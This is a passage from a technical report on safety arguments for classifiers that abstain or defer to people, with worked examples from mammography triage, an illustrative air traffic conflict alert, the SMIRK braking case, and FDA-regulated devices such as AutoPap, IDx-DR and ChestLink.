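A Dutch study, described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), has the same limitation. Sarah Verboom and colleagues used half of 41,469 past mammography exams to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. The hybrid strategy used the AI's result for the 38% of exams where its prediction was certain, and double reading by radiologists for the rest. It found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for double reading alone, and recalled almost the same share of women for further tests. The AI performed worse on the exams it declined, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 compared with 0.96 for the others, although cancer was about equally common in both groups. It was more likely to decline exams of younger women with dense breasts.

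Prospective trials are more informative because radiologists work with the new system while it runs. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which the AI declared low-risk exams normal without human reading. As the fallback, radiologists read the remaining exams twice, with AI support. Their workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But they also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, and the trial did not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard reading.

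The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each exam, so at least one radiologist read every exam. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that this reduced radiologists' screen reading by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29% without more false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, bears most directly on total harm because it includes cancers missed by either the AI's sorting or the radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, among nearly 106,000 participants.

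Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how to choose a threshold using such a total. They applied an AI risk score to 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer, and simulated a system in which radiologists no longer read the low-scoring exams.

| | Cut-off 0.20 | Cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
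| Exams no longer read | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had found | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining exams | 66 | 129 |

The higher cut-off gives the best balance by a standard measure of the AI's own accuracy, but the system would miss 141 cancers that radiologists had found. Radiologists could not make up for this even if they found all 66 cancers they had missed in the remaining exams. At the lower cut-off, they would make up for the loss by finding 30 of the 129 they had missed, or 23%. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration and say that the true figure is unknown. If it were 10%, the system would miss 17 more cancers than standard reading does. The choice of cut-off therefore depends on how radiologists perform with the new mix of cases, which can't be determined from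 past readings.

That performance could also change over time. At the lower cut-off, cancer would be present in 1.1% of the exams radiologists read instead of 0.76%, and Bernstein and colleagues note that people may find more cancers when cancers are less rare and there are fewer exams to read. But radiologists who read fewer exams get less practice, especially with normal ones, and might become slower or recall more healthy women. The Spanish trial was unlikely to detect such a loss because standard double reading of every exam continued alongside the AI strategy. A team would have to measure the fallback again after a year or two of normal use.

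Once a system is in service, the team can compare cases just above the threshold, which the classifier answers, with cases just below it, which a person decides. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) develops this approach. Since the two groups are otherwise much alike, a difference in accuracy shows whether deferral helps at the threshold. The comparison gives little evidence about cases far below the threshold, and the paper leaves the effect of deferral on people's behaviour to future work.

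The best number of deferrals also depends on who receives them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes a program that divides the task of matching 20 patients to a resource between people and an algorithm. It learns how many patients to give each from the people's measured performance. The best result for the most reliable people came from having them match all 20.

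Testing a fallback usually takes fewer cases than testing the classifier, because its permitted failure rate is higher. By the rule of three, about 300 declined cases without a failure would show that the fallback fails on fewer than 1% of such cases. The usual staff should handle the test cases at their normal pace and see the same screen messages as in service. To test standby drivers, the team could stage unannounced hazards on a test track. If drivers failed in three out of ten of these tests, handing over to them would reduce harm only where the classifier was more than 30% likely to be wrong. The vehicle would need another fallback for the other declined cases.

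## How the safety argument is put together

A safety case starts from one broad claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and divides it into narrower claims until there is evidence for each. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. A defeater is anything that would make a claim false or stop the evidence from supporting it.

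The narrower claims for an abstaining classifier concern the hazard, the test data, the threshold, the error rates, calibration, changed conditions, the fallback, and control of the system in service. The example below applies all eight to an air traffic conflict alert. For each pair of converging aircraft, the alert warns the controller, stays silent or reports that it is unsure. All the numbers are illustrative. A control centre handles 100,000 such encounters a year, and in 1,000 of them the aircraft would come dangerously close if nobody acted.

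### The hazard and the error budget

The hazard is that two aircraft come dangerously close because the controller overlooks them and the alert gives no timely warning. Suppose controllers resolve 99% of dangerous encounters without help, so that 10 a year depend on the alert. If the tolerable rate is one such event in ten years, the alert may fail on 1% of dangerous encounters. It fails if it stays silent, or if it shows "unsure" and the controller then overlooks the danger. The team allows 0.8 percentage points for the first kind of failure and 0.2 for the second. It also limits false alarms to 1,200 a year, because controllers may start to ignore an alert that is often wrong.

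Hawkins and McDermid, in *The Use of Bayesian Networks in Critical Applications*, make a similar split for a simplified fire detector. Missing a fire is a hazard, but so is a false alarm, because automatic fire-fighting equipment can endanger people nearby. They also show why the probability for a single case cannot replace an error budget. When one of the four sensors reports a fire, their network puts the probability of a fire at 11.8%. The report is probably a false alarm, but a system that dismissed all such reports would ignore a real fire about one time in eight. They suggest a third action, waiting for more readings, with a small penalty for the delay.

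The conflict alert can also wait for more data, because new radar positions arrive every six seconds. But waiting for three more sweeps takes 18 seconds, so the requirement needs a deadline. An encounter counts as a miss if neither a warning nor an "unsure" report has appeared by 60 seconds before the closest approach.

The final test will measure the alert on all dangerous encounters, but safety depends on the alert only in the 10 a year that controllers overlook. If wrong altitude reports mislead both the controllers and the alert, the alert might fail in 10% of those 10 encounters rather than 1%, or once a year instead of once in ten years. The team can look for such shared causes by replaying past incidents that controllers overlooked, though there may be only a few dozen.

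### Data, threshold and final test

The test data must match the operational profile. The team uses every encounter from a full year of recordings in the same airspace, so that storms, holidays and night flights appear as often as they do in service. It counts encounters rather than radar sweeps and keeps all of that year's recordings out of the training data.

The recordings don't contain the right answers, because controllers usually separate aircraft long before they get close. Analysts have to project the original flight paths forward and label whether they would have conflicted. Errors in these labels can defeat the claim. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a study of an eye disease model that made 30% fewer errors once specialists set its labels by resolving their disagreements instead of by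 majority vote. A new approach route would also defeat the claim, because the recordings contain no traffic on it.

The team then freezes the threshold and records it before anyone runs the final test. AMLAS, from the University of York, requires verification to be independent of development and requires the team to log how it kept the verification data from the developers. If the team makes a second attempt after a failed test, it can no longer claim that it fixed the rule in advance, unless the test plan allowed for another attempt. An ambiguous rule also invalidates this claim. For example, in the platoon simulation by Arshadizadeh and colleagues, the formula rejects a traffic sign image if any of three colour tests fails, but one sentence in the paper requires all three to fail.

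Suppose the final test of the conflict alert gives these results.

| | Warns | Unsure | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 950 | 47 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Harmless encounters | 990 | 1,953 | 96,057 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 2,000 | 96,060 | 100,000 |

With 3 misses in 1,000 dangerous encounters, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is just under 0.8%, so the alert passes. One more miss would have raised the bound to 0.9%. The 990 false alarms are also within their limit, even allowing for chance. The overall residual error rate, 1.0%, would barely change if there were 30 misses instead of 3, so misses and false alarms need separate bounds.

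A bound that holds on average can fail for a subgroup. If 100 of the dangerous encounters involve helicopters and all three misses are among them, the miss rate for helicopters is 3%, with an upper bound of about 7.6%. Even with no misses, the team would need 375 dangerous helicopter encounters, or nearly four years of recordings, to show a rate below 0.8%. Until it has that data, it could set a stricter threshold for helicopters or rely on the existing alert for them.

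### Calibration and changed conditions

Because the error bounds come from counted errors, calibration matters here only if controllers see the probabilities or if the team later wants to move the threshold. The team can check calibration by adding up the probabilities of danger that the alert gave to the 2,000 unsure encounters. The total should be close to 47, the number that were dangerous. If it is only 10, the alert understates the danger almost fivefold. The same check is weak for the silent encounters because only 3 were dangerous, which is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 1 to 8. Overestimates and underestimates can also cancel out, so the team should repeat the check for each type of traffic and each range of probabilities.

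The team can support the claim that the system detects distribution shift by replaying recordings from another control centre, or from a faulty radar, and measuring how soon the detector reacts. The team also has to specify how the system responds to a detected shift. Arshadizadeh and colleagues define six states for their simulated vehicles, from "fully safe" to a critical failure of the sign reader, each with its own response. The conflict alert could report "unsure" more often in one sector, or switch the whole airspace back to the existing rule-based alert.

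A detector that compares new inputs with old ones misses changes in which answer is correct. If the authorities increase the minimum distance between aircraft, the same flight paths may now count as dangerous, although the radar data look the same. Only newly labelled encounters or a review of the rules would reveal that the alert is out of date.

### The fallback and control in service

The 2,000 "unsure" reports average five or six a day, which controllers could easily handle if they were evenly spread. A thunderstorm that diverts traffic might produce 40 in an hour, so the team has to test the fallback at that rate.

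The safety argument also has to show that controllers recognise the dangerous cases. In the test, 47 of the 1,000 dangerous encounters ended in "unsure", which puts the upper bound on the rate of such cases at about 6%. To stay within the 0.2% allotted to this failure, controllers may overlook at most one in 30 of these cases. To show this, they would have to handle about 90 dangerous "unsure" cases in a simulator without overlooking any. The claim could still prove false in service, because about 98% of "unsure" reports concern harmless encounters, and after a year of them controllers may respond less carefully than they did in the simulator.

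In service, the team logs every output with the software version, the radar data and the conditions, and counts misses and false alarms separately. Salako and Muhammad cite a large US trial of vehicle warning systems to show what such logging can achieve. The trial recorded data ten times a second with synchronised video, so analysts could later classify alerts as valid, false or missed.

Monitoring may be slow to show that the alert has got worse. At the rate found in the test, the alert would miss about three dangerous encounters a year. A rule to investigate after seven misses in a year would rarely trigger an investigation at that rate, but if the true rate doubled to six, it would trigger one in only about 39% of years.

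The test result no longer applies after any change to the alert, including retraining. A supplier's update to the radar software can have the same effect, even if the classifier is unchanged. Some systems have no fixed version because they keep learning in service. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that in most cases it is probably infeasible to show that every possible change in their behaviour is safe.

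### What the main frameworks require

AMLAS gives the most detailed instructions for an argument like this. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each has a template for its part of the argument. The acceptable error rate has to come from the safety analysis of the whole system, as in the budget above, because AMLAS does not supply one. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, since misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than misreading it as 70.

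AMLAS deals with uncertain outputs mainly at deployment. It assumes that some outputs will be wrong and requires developers to predict and log the likely errors, monitor for them in service and show that the system responds safely. A low confidence score is one possible warning sign of an error. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector that is right on 80% of images takes a majority vote over several images. With five images, the vote would be right 94% of the time, but only if the errors were independent.

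The method is in use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes applications in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error.

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 as a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. Salako and Muhammad describe it as adapting two older standards into guidance for safety claims about AI in vehicles. ISO 26262 deals with faults, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a function that works as designed but isn't good enough. A confidently wrong output usually belongs under ISO 21448, because the network has calculated exactly what its weights specify.

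ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies across industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as the conflict alert; conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, an approach that a rule-based backup could follow; and AI used to design safety functions. As the testing company Nemko points out, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. Its planned successor, TS 22440, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, entered the work programme in May 2024. A team that wants to rely on it would need to check whether ISO and IEC have published it.

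UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, covers the safety case and does not set a maximum error rate. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims before deployment.

Assurance 2.0 is a method rather than a standard. Its proponents want assurance to be continuous, to treat evidence probabilistically and to include an explicit search for defeaters, which are ways a claim could be false. The team writes down each defeater, then refutes it, changes the system or records the remaining doubt. In the conflict alert's safety case, the team would keep the shared altitude error on record as an open defeater until it had replayed the past incidents.

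### The SMIRK safety case

Detailed public safety cases for learned components are rare. Douthwaite (2018), in *The Assurance of Bayesian Networks for Mission Critical Systems*, found no published literature on systems based on Bayesian networks in directly safety-critical roles. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. They followed AMLAS and released the code and data.

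SMIRK's radar finds an object in the car's path, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian. An autoencoder then rejects detections that look unlike the training images, and SMIRK brakes only for those that pass. When it abstains by rejecting a detection, the car does not brake, and the driver must respond to any pedestrian. Borg and colleagues added this check to prevent needless braking, which a driver cannot counteract.

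The table gives the number of images with each kind of error in the final test. The main limits apply within 80 metres, and the last three rows cover all distances.

| | Network alone | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 metres | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed: man | 54 | 2,600 |
| Missed: woman | 74 | 87 |
| Missed: child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

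Rejection brought false detections below the limit of 0.1% of images, which the network alone had exceeded. But it raised the number of missed pedestrians fourteenfold, and all the extra misses were within 50 metres of the car. About 92% of them involved a simulated construction worker, the only man in the test. A plausible reason is that the autoencoder's training images showed only three adults, all in casual or business clothes. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it also keeps rejecting it, so a single bad image could prevent braking for the rest of an encounter.

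SMIRK still passed, because the requirements allowed it to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images, and it missed them in 3.2%. The safety case's log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and unreliable rejection at close range, but not the construction worker. SMIRK did brake for this figure in all eight simulated drives that included it, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

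Several claims had good support. The developers chose the network's confidence threshold on development data, and engineers from another company ran the final test on data not used in development. The simulator supplied exact labels. Reporting results separately for each group also made it possible to find the problem with the construction worker.

Other claims were largely assumptions. The safety case states that it assumes the requirements given to the module are correct. Borg and colleagues took the 93% accuracy target from an example in AMLAS and checked that it worked for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injuries. One requirement was to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, but the 208,884 images in the final test showed only three different people. The objects SMIRK had to ignore were cubes and pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that such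 examples have limited validity, and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

The tests of the whole system counted a drive as a success if SMIRK started braking. In one drive counted as a success, the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting the pedestrian. There was even less evidence for the fallback, which was the driver. The team judged that drivers could easily brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed, but did not test any drivers.

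### Whether confidence in the argument can be a number

A bound such as "below 0.8% with 95% confidence" accounts only for random variation in the test sample. It does not account for the possibility that the labels are wrong or that the operational profile has changed. Safety engineers disagree about whether to quantify such doubts.

Zhao and colleagues argue for basing the starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference on evidence from development. They divide a network's error into three parts, which come from unavoidable overlap between the classes, the limits of the chosen architecture and imperfect training. Evidence from each stage of development can then raise confidence that one of these parts is small.

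Numbers are useful because doubt about the argument can matter more than the measured error rate. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the conflict alert's miss rate is at most 0.8%, and believes that it would be 20% if the argument were wrong. The expected miss rate could then be as high as 1.8%, mostly because of the 5% doubt, and a team that reported only the 0.8% bound would hide this.

Doubts about separate bounds also add up. The conflict alert's budget relies on three 95% bounds, covering silent misses, the share of dangerous encounters that end in "unsure", and the controllers' failures. The chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. To guarantee 95% overall, the team would need about 98.3% confidence in each bound, and the simulator test would need about 123 clean cases instead of 90.

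The objection is that these calculations need observed frequencies, and nobody has a frequency for "the analysts labelled the encounters correctly" or "the hazard analysis left nothing out". If an assessor gives each of the eight claims 99% confidence, the whole argument is at least 92% certain, but at 90% each, that minimum drops to 20%. An experienced engineer might find either 99% or 90% reasonable, and it would be hard to find out which was right because each system is different and accidents are rare. A single total can also make a weak claim hard to see, and it leaves out defeaters that nobody has thought of. AMLAS avoids the problem by using written justifications instead of an overall score.

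The objection seems right about the overall confidence figure, but a team can still use rough numbers to find out which doubts matter most, as in the example with the 5% doubt, without presenting the result as the probability that the system is safe. In SMIRK, an overall figure would probably not have revealed the problem with the construction worker, but asking how the claim about appearance could be false might have.

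When there is doubt about a system's safety, gathering more evidence is often better than estimating the doubt more precisely. Zhao and colleagues describe putting a system into service under restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. The conflict alert could run for a year alongside the existing alert without showing its output to controllers. If it missed three of another 1,000 dangerous encounters, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall from just under 0.8% to about 0.6%. The team could also use the new cases to check its labels and operational profile.

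## How medical device regulators treat withheld and wrong results

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a machine to classify some cervical smears as needing no human review. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor and returns no result if the photographs are too poor. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it is highly confident, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The smear machine and ChestLink can give only the answer "normal" without a human, so their only possible confident error is to miss disease, whereas IDx-DR can also confidently report disease that isn't there.

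### Equivocal results must stay in the count

Regulators judge diagnostic tests mainly by sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Neither definition covers inconclusive results, so a manufacturer could drop those cases and calculate both figures from the rest.

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) lists leaving equivocal results out of accuracy calculations among its "statistically inappropriate practices", because it will probably bias the estimates. The FDA suggests reporting two sets of figures, one with the equivocal results counted as positive and one with them counted as negative. It also asks for the number of equivocal results among people with and without the disease, and for an account of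 everyone who entered the study. The guidance is not legally binding, and the FDA accepts that reporting both sets of figures may not suit every test.

The guidance contains a worked example with 220 people and no equivocal results. The test is positive for 44 of the 51 people with the disease and negative for 168 of the 169 without it. Suppose the study had also included 20 people with equivocal results, 9 of whom had the disease.

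| How the 20 equivocal results count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 44 of 51 (86.3%) | 168 of 169 (99.4%) |
| As positive | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 168 of 180 (93.3%) |
| As negative | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | 179 of 180 (99.4%) |
| As errors | 44 of 60 (73.3%) | 168 of 180 (93.3%) |

The test gave a positive result to only 73.3% of the people with the disease. Excluding equivocal results raises its reported sensitivity to 86.3% and keeps specificity at 99.4%. No single rule for counting the 20 people with equivocal results as positive or negative gives both figures. If the manufacturer also had the test withhold the 7 wrong results among people with the disease, its reported sensitivity would be 100%, although it would still have detected only 44 of the 60 people with the disease.

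The last row uses the harshest method, which counts every indeterminate result as an error. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of a guide to reporting diagnostic studies, quotes a study that did this. For a safety argument, the right method depends on what happens to the patient. If everyone with an equivocal result gets a full examination, it is fair to count those results as positive. If clinicians tend to read them as reassurance, as some apparently did in the deferral experiment with respiratory patients, it is more accurate to count them as negative.

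Some studies exclude cases for which the device gives no result. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, the smear-reading machine could not process 977 of 9,665 slides, about 10%. The researchers could not run these slides again and excluded them, although human readers had found 12 of them abnormal. The results therefore describe the machine's performance only on slides it could process, and a laboratory planning its staffing would have to allow for the rest.

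The FDA also warns against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers apply a better test only where the new test and the old one disagree, and then revise the results to match. This assumes that both tests are right whenever they agree. Checking only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. To get an unbiased estimate of sensitivity, the researchers would also have to apply the better test to at least a sample of the cases where the two tests agree.

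### Cervical smears that no person reads

In a cervical smear test, a laboratory worker examines a slide of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. Most slides are normal, so the work is repetitive. AutoPap, made by NeoPath and later renamed FocalPoint, ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells.

The FDA first approved NeoPath's AutoPap in 1995 for rechecking Pap smear slides that people had already read. When NeoPath asked to use it for first readings, an FDA panel recommended against approval in September 1996 and called for prospective studies, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. NeoPath then ran a prospective study with more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

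*The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology* (1998) reports a study that compared AutoPap-assisted screening with usual laboratory practice. Laboratory staff first read every slide in the usual way and rechecked a random 10%. AutoPap then ranked the same slides by how likely they were to be abnormal. The lowest-ranking quarter were archived as normal without being read. Staff read the other three quarters, and read about 15% of the highest-ranking slides a second time. A further review settled any disagreements between the two procedures. The AutoPap procedure found more of the abnormal slides and raised fewer false alarms than the usual procedure.

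This comparison shows that the combined procedure was better than the usual one. It is weaker evidence of how many abnormal slides AutoPap sent to the archive, because the further review covered disagreements and would have missed any abnormal slide that both staff and AutoPap passed. The FDA set out its objection to relying on disagreements nine years after this study.

The FDA approved the new use on 5 May 1998. Its conditions, which beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, limit what the machine may decide:

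- It may mark up to 25% of the slides it processes successfully as needing no further review.
- It must select at least 15% for a second human reading.
- Laboratories may not use it on slides they have designated "high risk".
- Trained staff must operate it under a qualified supervisor.

CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* lists what makes a slide high risk, including an earlier abnormal result, HIV infection and bleeding after menopause. Excluding these patients lowers the number of errors even if the machine works equally well on their slides. If it misses the same share of disease in every group, a group where disease is five times as common will have five times as many misses per 1,000 slides.

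The cap on the share of slides makes the system a classifier with bounded coverage, but it does not directly limit the number of misses. In a population with more disease, the lowest-ranking quarter could contain more abnormal slides and still meet the condition.

The best evidence on those slides came later, from a British trial. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) analysed samples from 72,837 women. For two thirds of the women, staff read the slides both with and without automated help, and the worse result decided how the women were treated. The trial used two automated systems, but only FocalPoint could classify slides as needing no human reading. It did so for 22% of slides, which accounted for 3.1% of the serious precancers (or worse) that the trial detected.

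About 1.5% of the women whose slides staff read both ways had such a condition. At that rate, 10,000 slides would include about 150 cases, and about 5 of those would be among the 2,200 slides that nobody needed to read. A random sample of 2,200 slides would include about 33. These figures leave out cases that every reading in the trial missed.

Across the two systems, reading with automated help was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading. For slides that needed review, the machines directed staff to the parts most likely to contain abnormal cells. In most of the missed cases, the machine had presented the abnormal cells and the reader did not recognise them. A safety case that concentrated on the machines' unaided answers would have missed these errors, which were the larger problem. Staff also found assisted reading more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automated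 reading overall, but judged the "no further review" option very reliable and likely to save money.

The FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler* (2018) describes a later fault, in which machines might fail to start in rooms colder than 15°C and so give no output. The manufacturer stated that this could not harm patients, because staff would read the slides themselves and the machine could not release a wrong result. It corrected the label and let laboratories keep using the machines. The Florence group uses the same reasoning to argue for turning wrong outputs into missing ones. The reasoning holds as long as the laboratory still has enough trained readers to take over.

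### IDx-DR and the unreadable photograph

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which timely treatment often prevents. IDx-DR uses photographs of the retina to detect "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it. Clinics without an eye specialist can use it. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for types of device with no approved predecessor.

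The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, describes a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and three expert readers graded them by majority vote without knowing the software's results. The table gives the results for the 857 patients whose images the experts could grade.

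| IDx-DR result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 208 | 649 | 857 |

The official sensitivity is 87.4% (173 of 198), and the official specificity is 89.5% (556 of 621). Both exclude the 38 patients without a result. Another passage in the summary gives the number of withheld or missing results as 33. Either number is about 4% of patients.

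Applying the FDA's advice on equivocal results affects whether IDx-DR passes. The study had to reach a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 82.5%. If the withheld results are counted as positive, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity is 85.7%, so the device meets both targets. If they are counted as negative, specificity is 90.0% but sensitivity falls to 83.2%, below the minimum. Whether the device met its targets therefore depends on whether patients without a result get an eye examination.

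In the device's warnings, the FDA tells staff to immediately retest the patient or refer them to an eye care provider if the device cannot produce a result. It also warns that a patient may have a sight-threatening condition if the device fails even after eye drops have widened their pupils. Ten of the 38 patients without a result (26%) had the disease, close to the 24% among the others. The instruction to refer is therefore well founded, since a missing result did not mean a patient was less likely to have the disease.

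The 4% also understates how often the device initially withholds a result. Only 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, and nearly a quarter needed the eye drops. For a clinic, most of the burden of abstention is the time spent retaking photographs.

The image-quality check did not prevent the 25 missed cases, because those photographs passed it. About one in 23 patients whom IDx-DR cleared had the disease. The misses were less serious than they might have been, since the device detected every patient whose retinopathy was above a certain severity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the study does not rule out a true sensitivity below the 85% target.

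The error rate among cleared patients depends on how common the disease is. The study deliberately recruited patients with poorly controlled blood sugar for part of the sample. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about one in 65 cleared patients had it, and that more than half of the patients with a positive result did not.

The FDA attached "special controls" to IDx-DR, and these conditions also apply to later devices of its type. Manufacturers must analyse the software's hazards, test it under the expected conditions of use and report confidence intervals for each measure of performance. They must train operators and show that the training works. The label must explain how image quality affects the result and warn that patients need follow-up care. Manufacturers also need a written protocol defining which technical changes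 could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, such a change requires a new submission to the FDA.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes a later version of IDx-DR that reports "insufficient quality" as one of three results. The company tested it on 850 patients from the original study and found a sensitivity of 87.69%. Reusing the same patients makes the comparison between versions fair, but it provides independent evidence only if the developers did not use those patients' images to develop the later version.

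Even the original study left withheld results out of one calculation. To test consistency, operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, and the summary reports 99.6% agreement. That figure excludes five sets of images, all from one patient, that the software rejected. Counting them as disagreements lowers the rate to 97.5%. The difference is harmless here, but a clinic would want to know that one patient repeatedly got no result.

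### A missed disease against a false alarm

The FDA accepted 25 misses in 198 cases, although it called false negatives the principal risk because they can delay treatment. It reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, that patients should be screened again, and that using the device as instructed does not replace their usual visits to an eye specialist. The FDA saw no significant risk in false positives, because they lead to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have every year anyway. However, it noted that repeated false alarms might make people pay less attention to the results.

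The FDA set separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity and then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks, rather than assigning a loss to each kind of error as Chow's rule requires. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, a device that just met both minimums would miss 15 patients and refer about 158 healthy ones. The FDA would tolerate these errors from this device, but that does not mean it considers a miss about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

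The consistency test suggests that IDx-DR's errors in repeated screenings are not independent, since 23 of the 24 patients got the same result every time. If the errors were independent, IDx-DR would miss only about 1.6% of patients twice. Photographing a missed patient again the same afternoon would probably give the same wrong result. A screening a year later may do better because the disease may have become easier to see, so the argument from repeated screening relies on patients coming back.

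The comparison also depends on what care patients would get without the device. A device that misses one case in eight may be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise have no eye examination, but it would be a poor substitute for a retina specialist. The FDA counted wider access to screening as a major benefit. A clinic that replaced an existing specialist service with IDx-DR would lose much of that benefit and would still miss cases.

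### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification in 2022 as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of the four main risk classes. A notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority to check manufacturers' evidence, assesses such devices. Oxipit called ChestLink the first approved imaging application to make diagnoses autonomously. In *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a reviewer for the consultancy Hardian Health confirmed that ChestLink's declaration of conformity was in order but preferred the term "partial autonomy", since the software finalises only normal reports.

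ChestLink has a narrow intended use. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* describes it as software that analyses X-rays of adults, signs off those it confirms as normal and sends the rest to a radiologist. Here, sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that ChestLink sends to a radiologist, and specificity is the share of normal ones that it signs off.

A Danish study compared ChestLink with two specialist radiologists, who did not know its results, and brought in a third when they disagreed. According to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, the radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink identified 120 of these as normal, or 28%. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study, because most patients had some abnormality. In a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays from primary care, Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of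 36.4% and no missed critical findings.

On its product page, the company offers to automate "up to 40%" of reporting. At the Finnish specificity, ChestLink could not reach that share even if every X-ray were normal. In a British study of 82,761 X-rays, described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, clinicians had considered about 45% normal. With a specificity between the Danish and Finnish figures, ChestLink would sign off 13% to 16% of a workload with that share of normal X-rays.

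The mix of patients also affects the error rate among signed-off reports. The table applies the Finnish sensitivity and specificity to two illustrative groups of 10,000 X-rays.

| | 60% normal | 28% normal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays signed off | 2,184 | 1,019 |
| Abnormal X-rays signed off | 8 | 14 |
| Share of signed-off reports that are wrong | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The second group has fewer signed-off reports and more errors, even though the software is the same. In practice the sensitivity may also change, because hospital patients have different abnormalities from people in primary care. A hospital can therefore learn little about its own risk from a single sensitivity figure on a product page.

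Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The hospital first runs it on past X-rays to estimate how many it could sign off, then uses it to draft reports that staff check, and only afterwards lets it report alone. This is a sensible way to find out how ChestLink performs on local patients, but it is the company's own framework, and the number of X-rays checked in the second stage limits what it can show. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 signed-off reports are wrong takes about 3,000 checked reports without an error. If ChestLink signs off 7.8% of X-rays, collecting those reports takes about 38,000 patients.

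Once the software reports alone, nobody routinely looks at the X-rays it signs off. Oxipit provides a dashboard where the hospital can trace each of these cases. A hospital could use it to pick a random sample for radiologists to read every month, which would be the most direct check for confident errors.

### The FDA's guidance on devices that use AI

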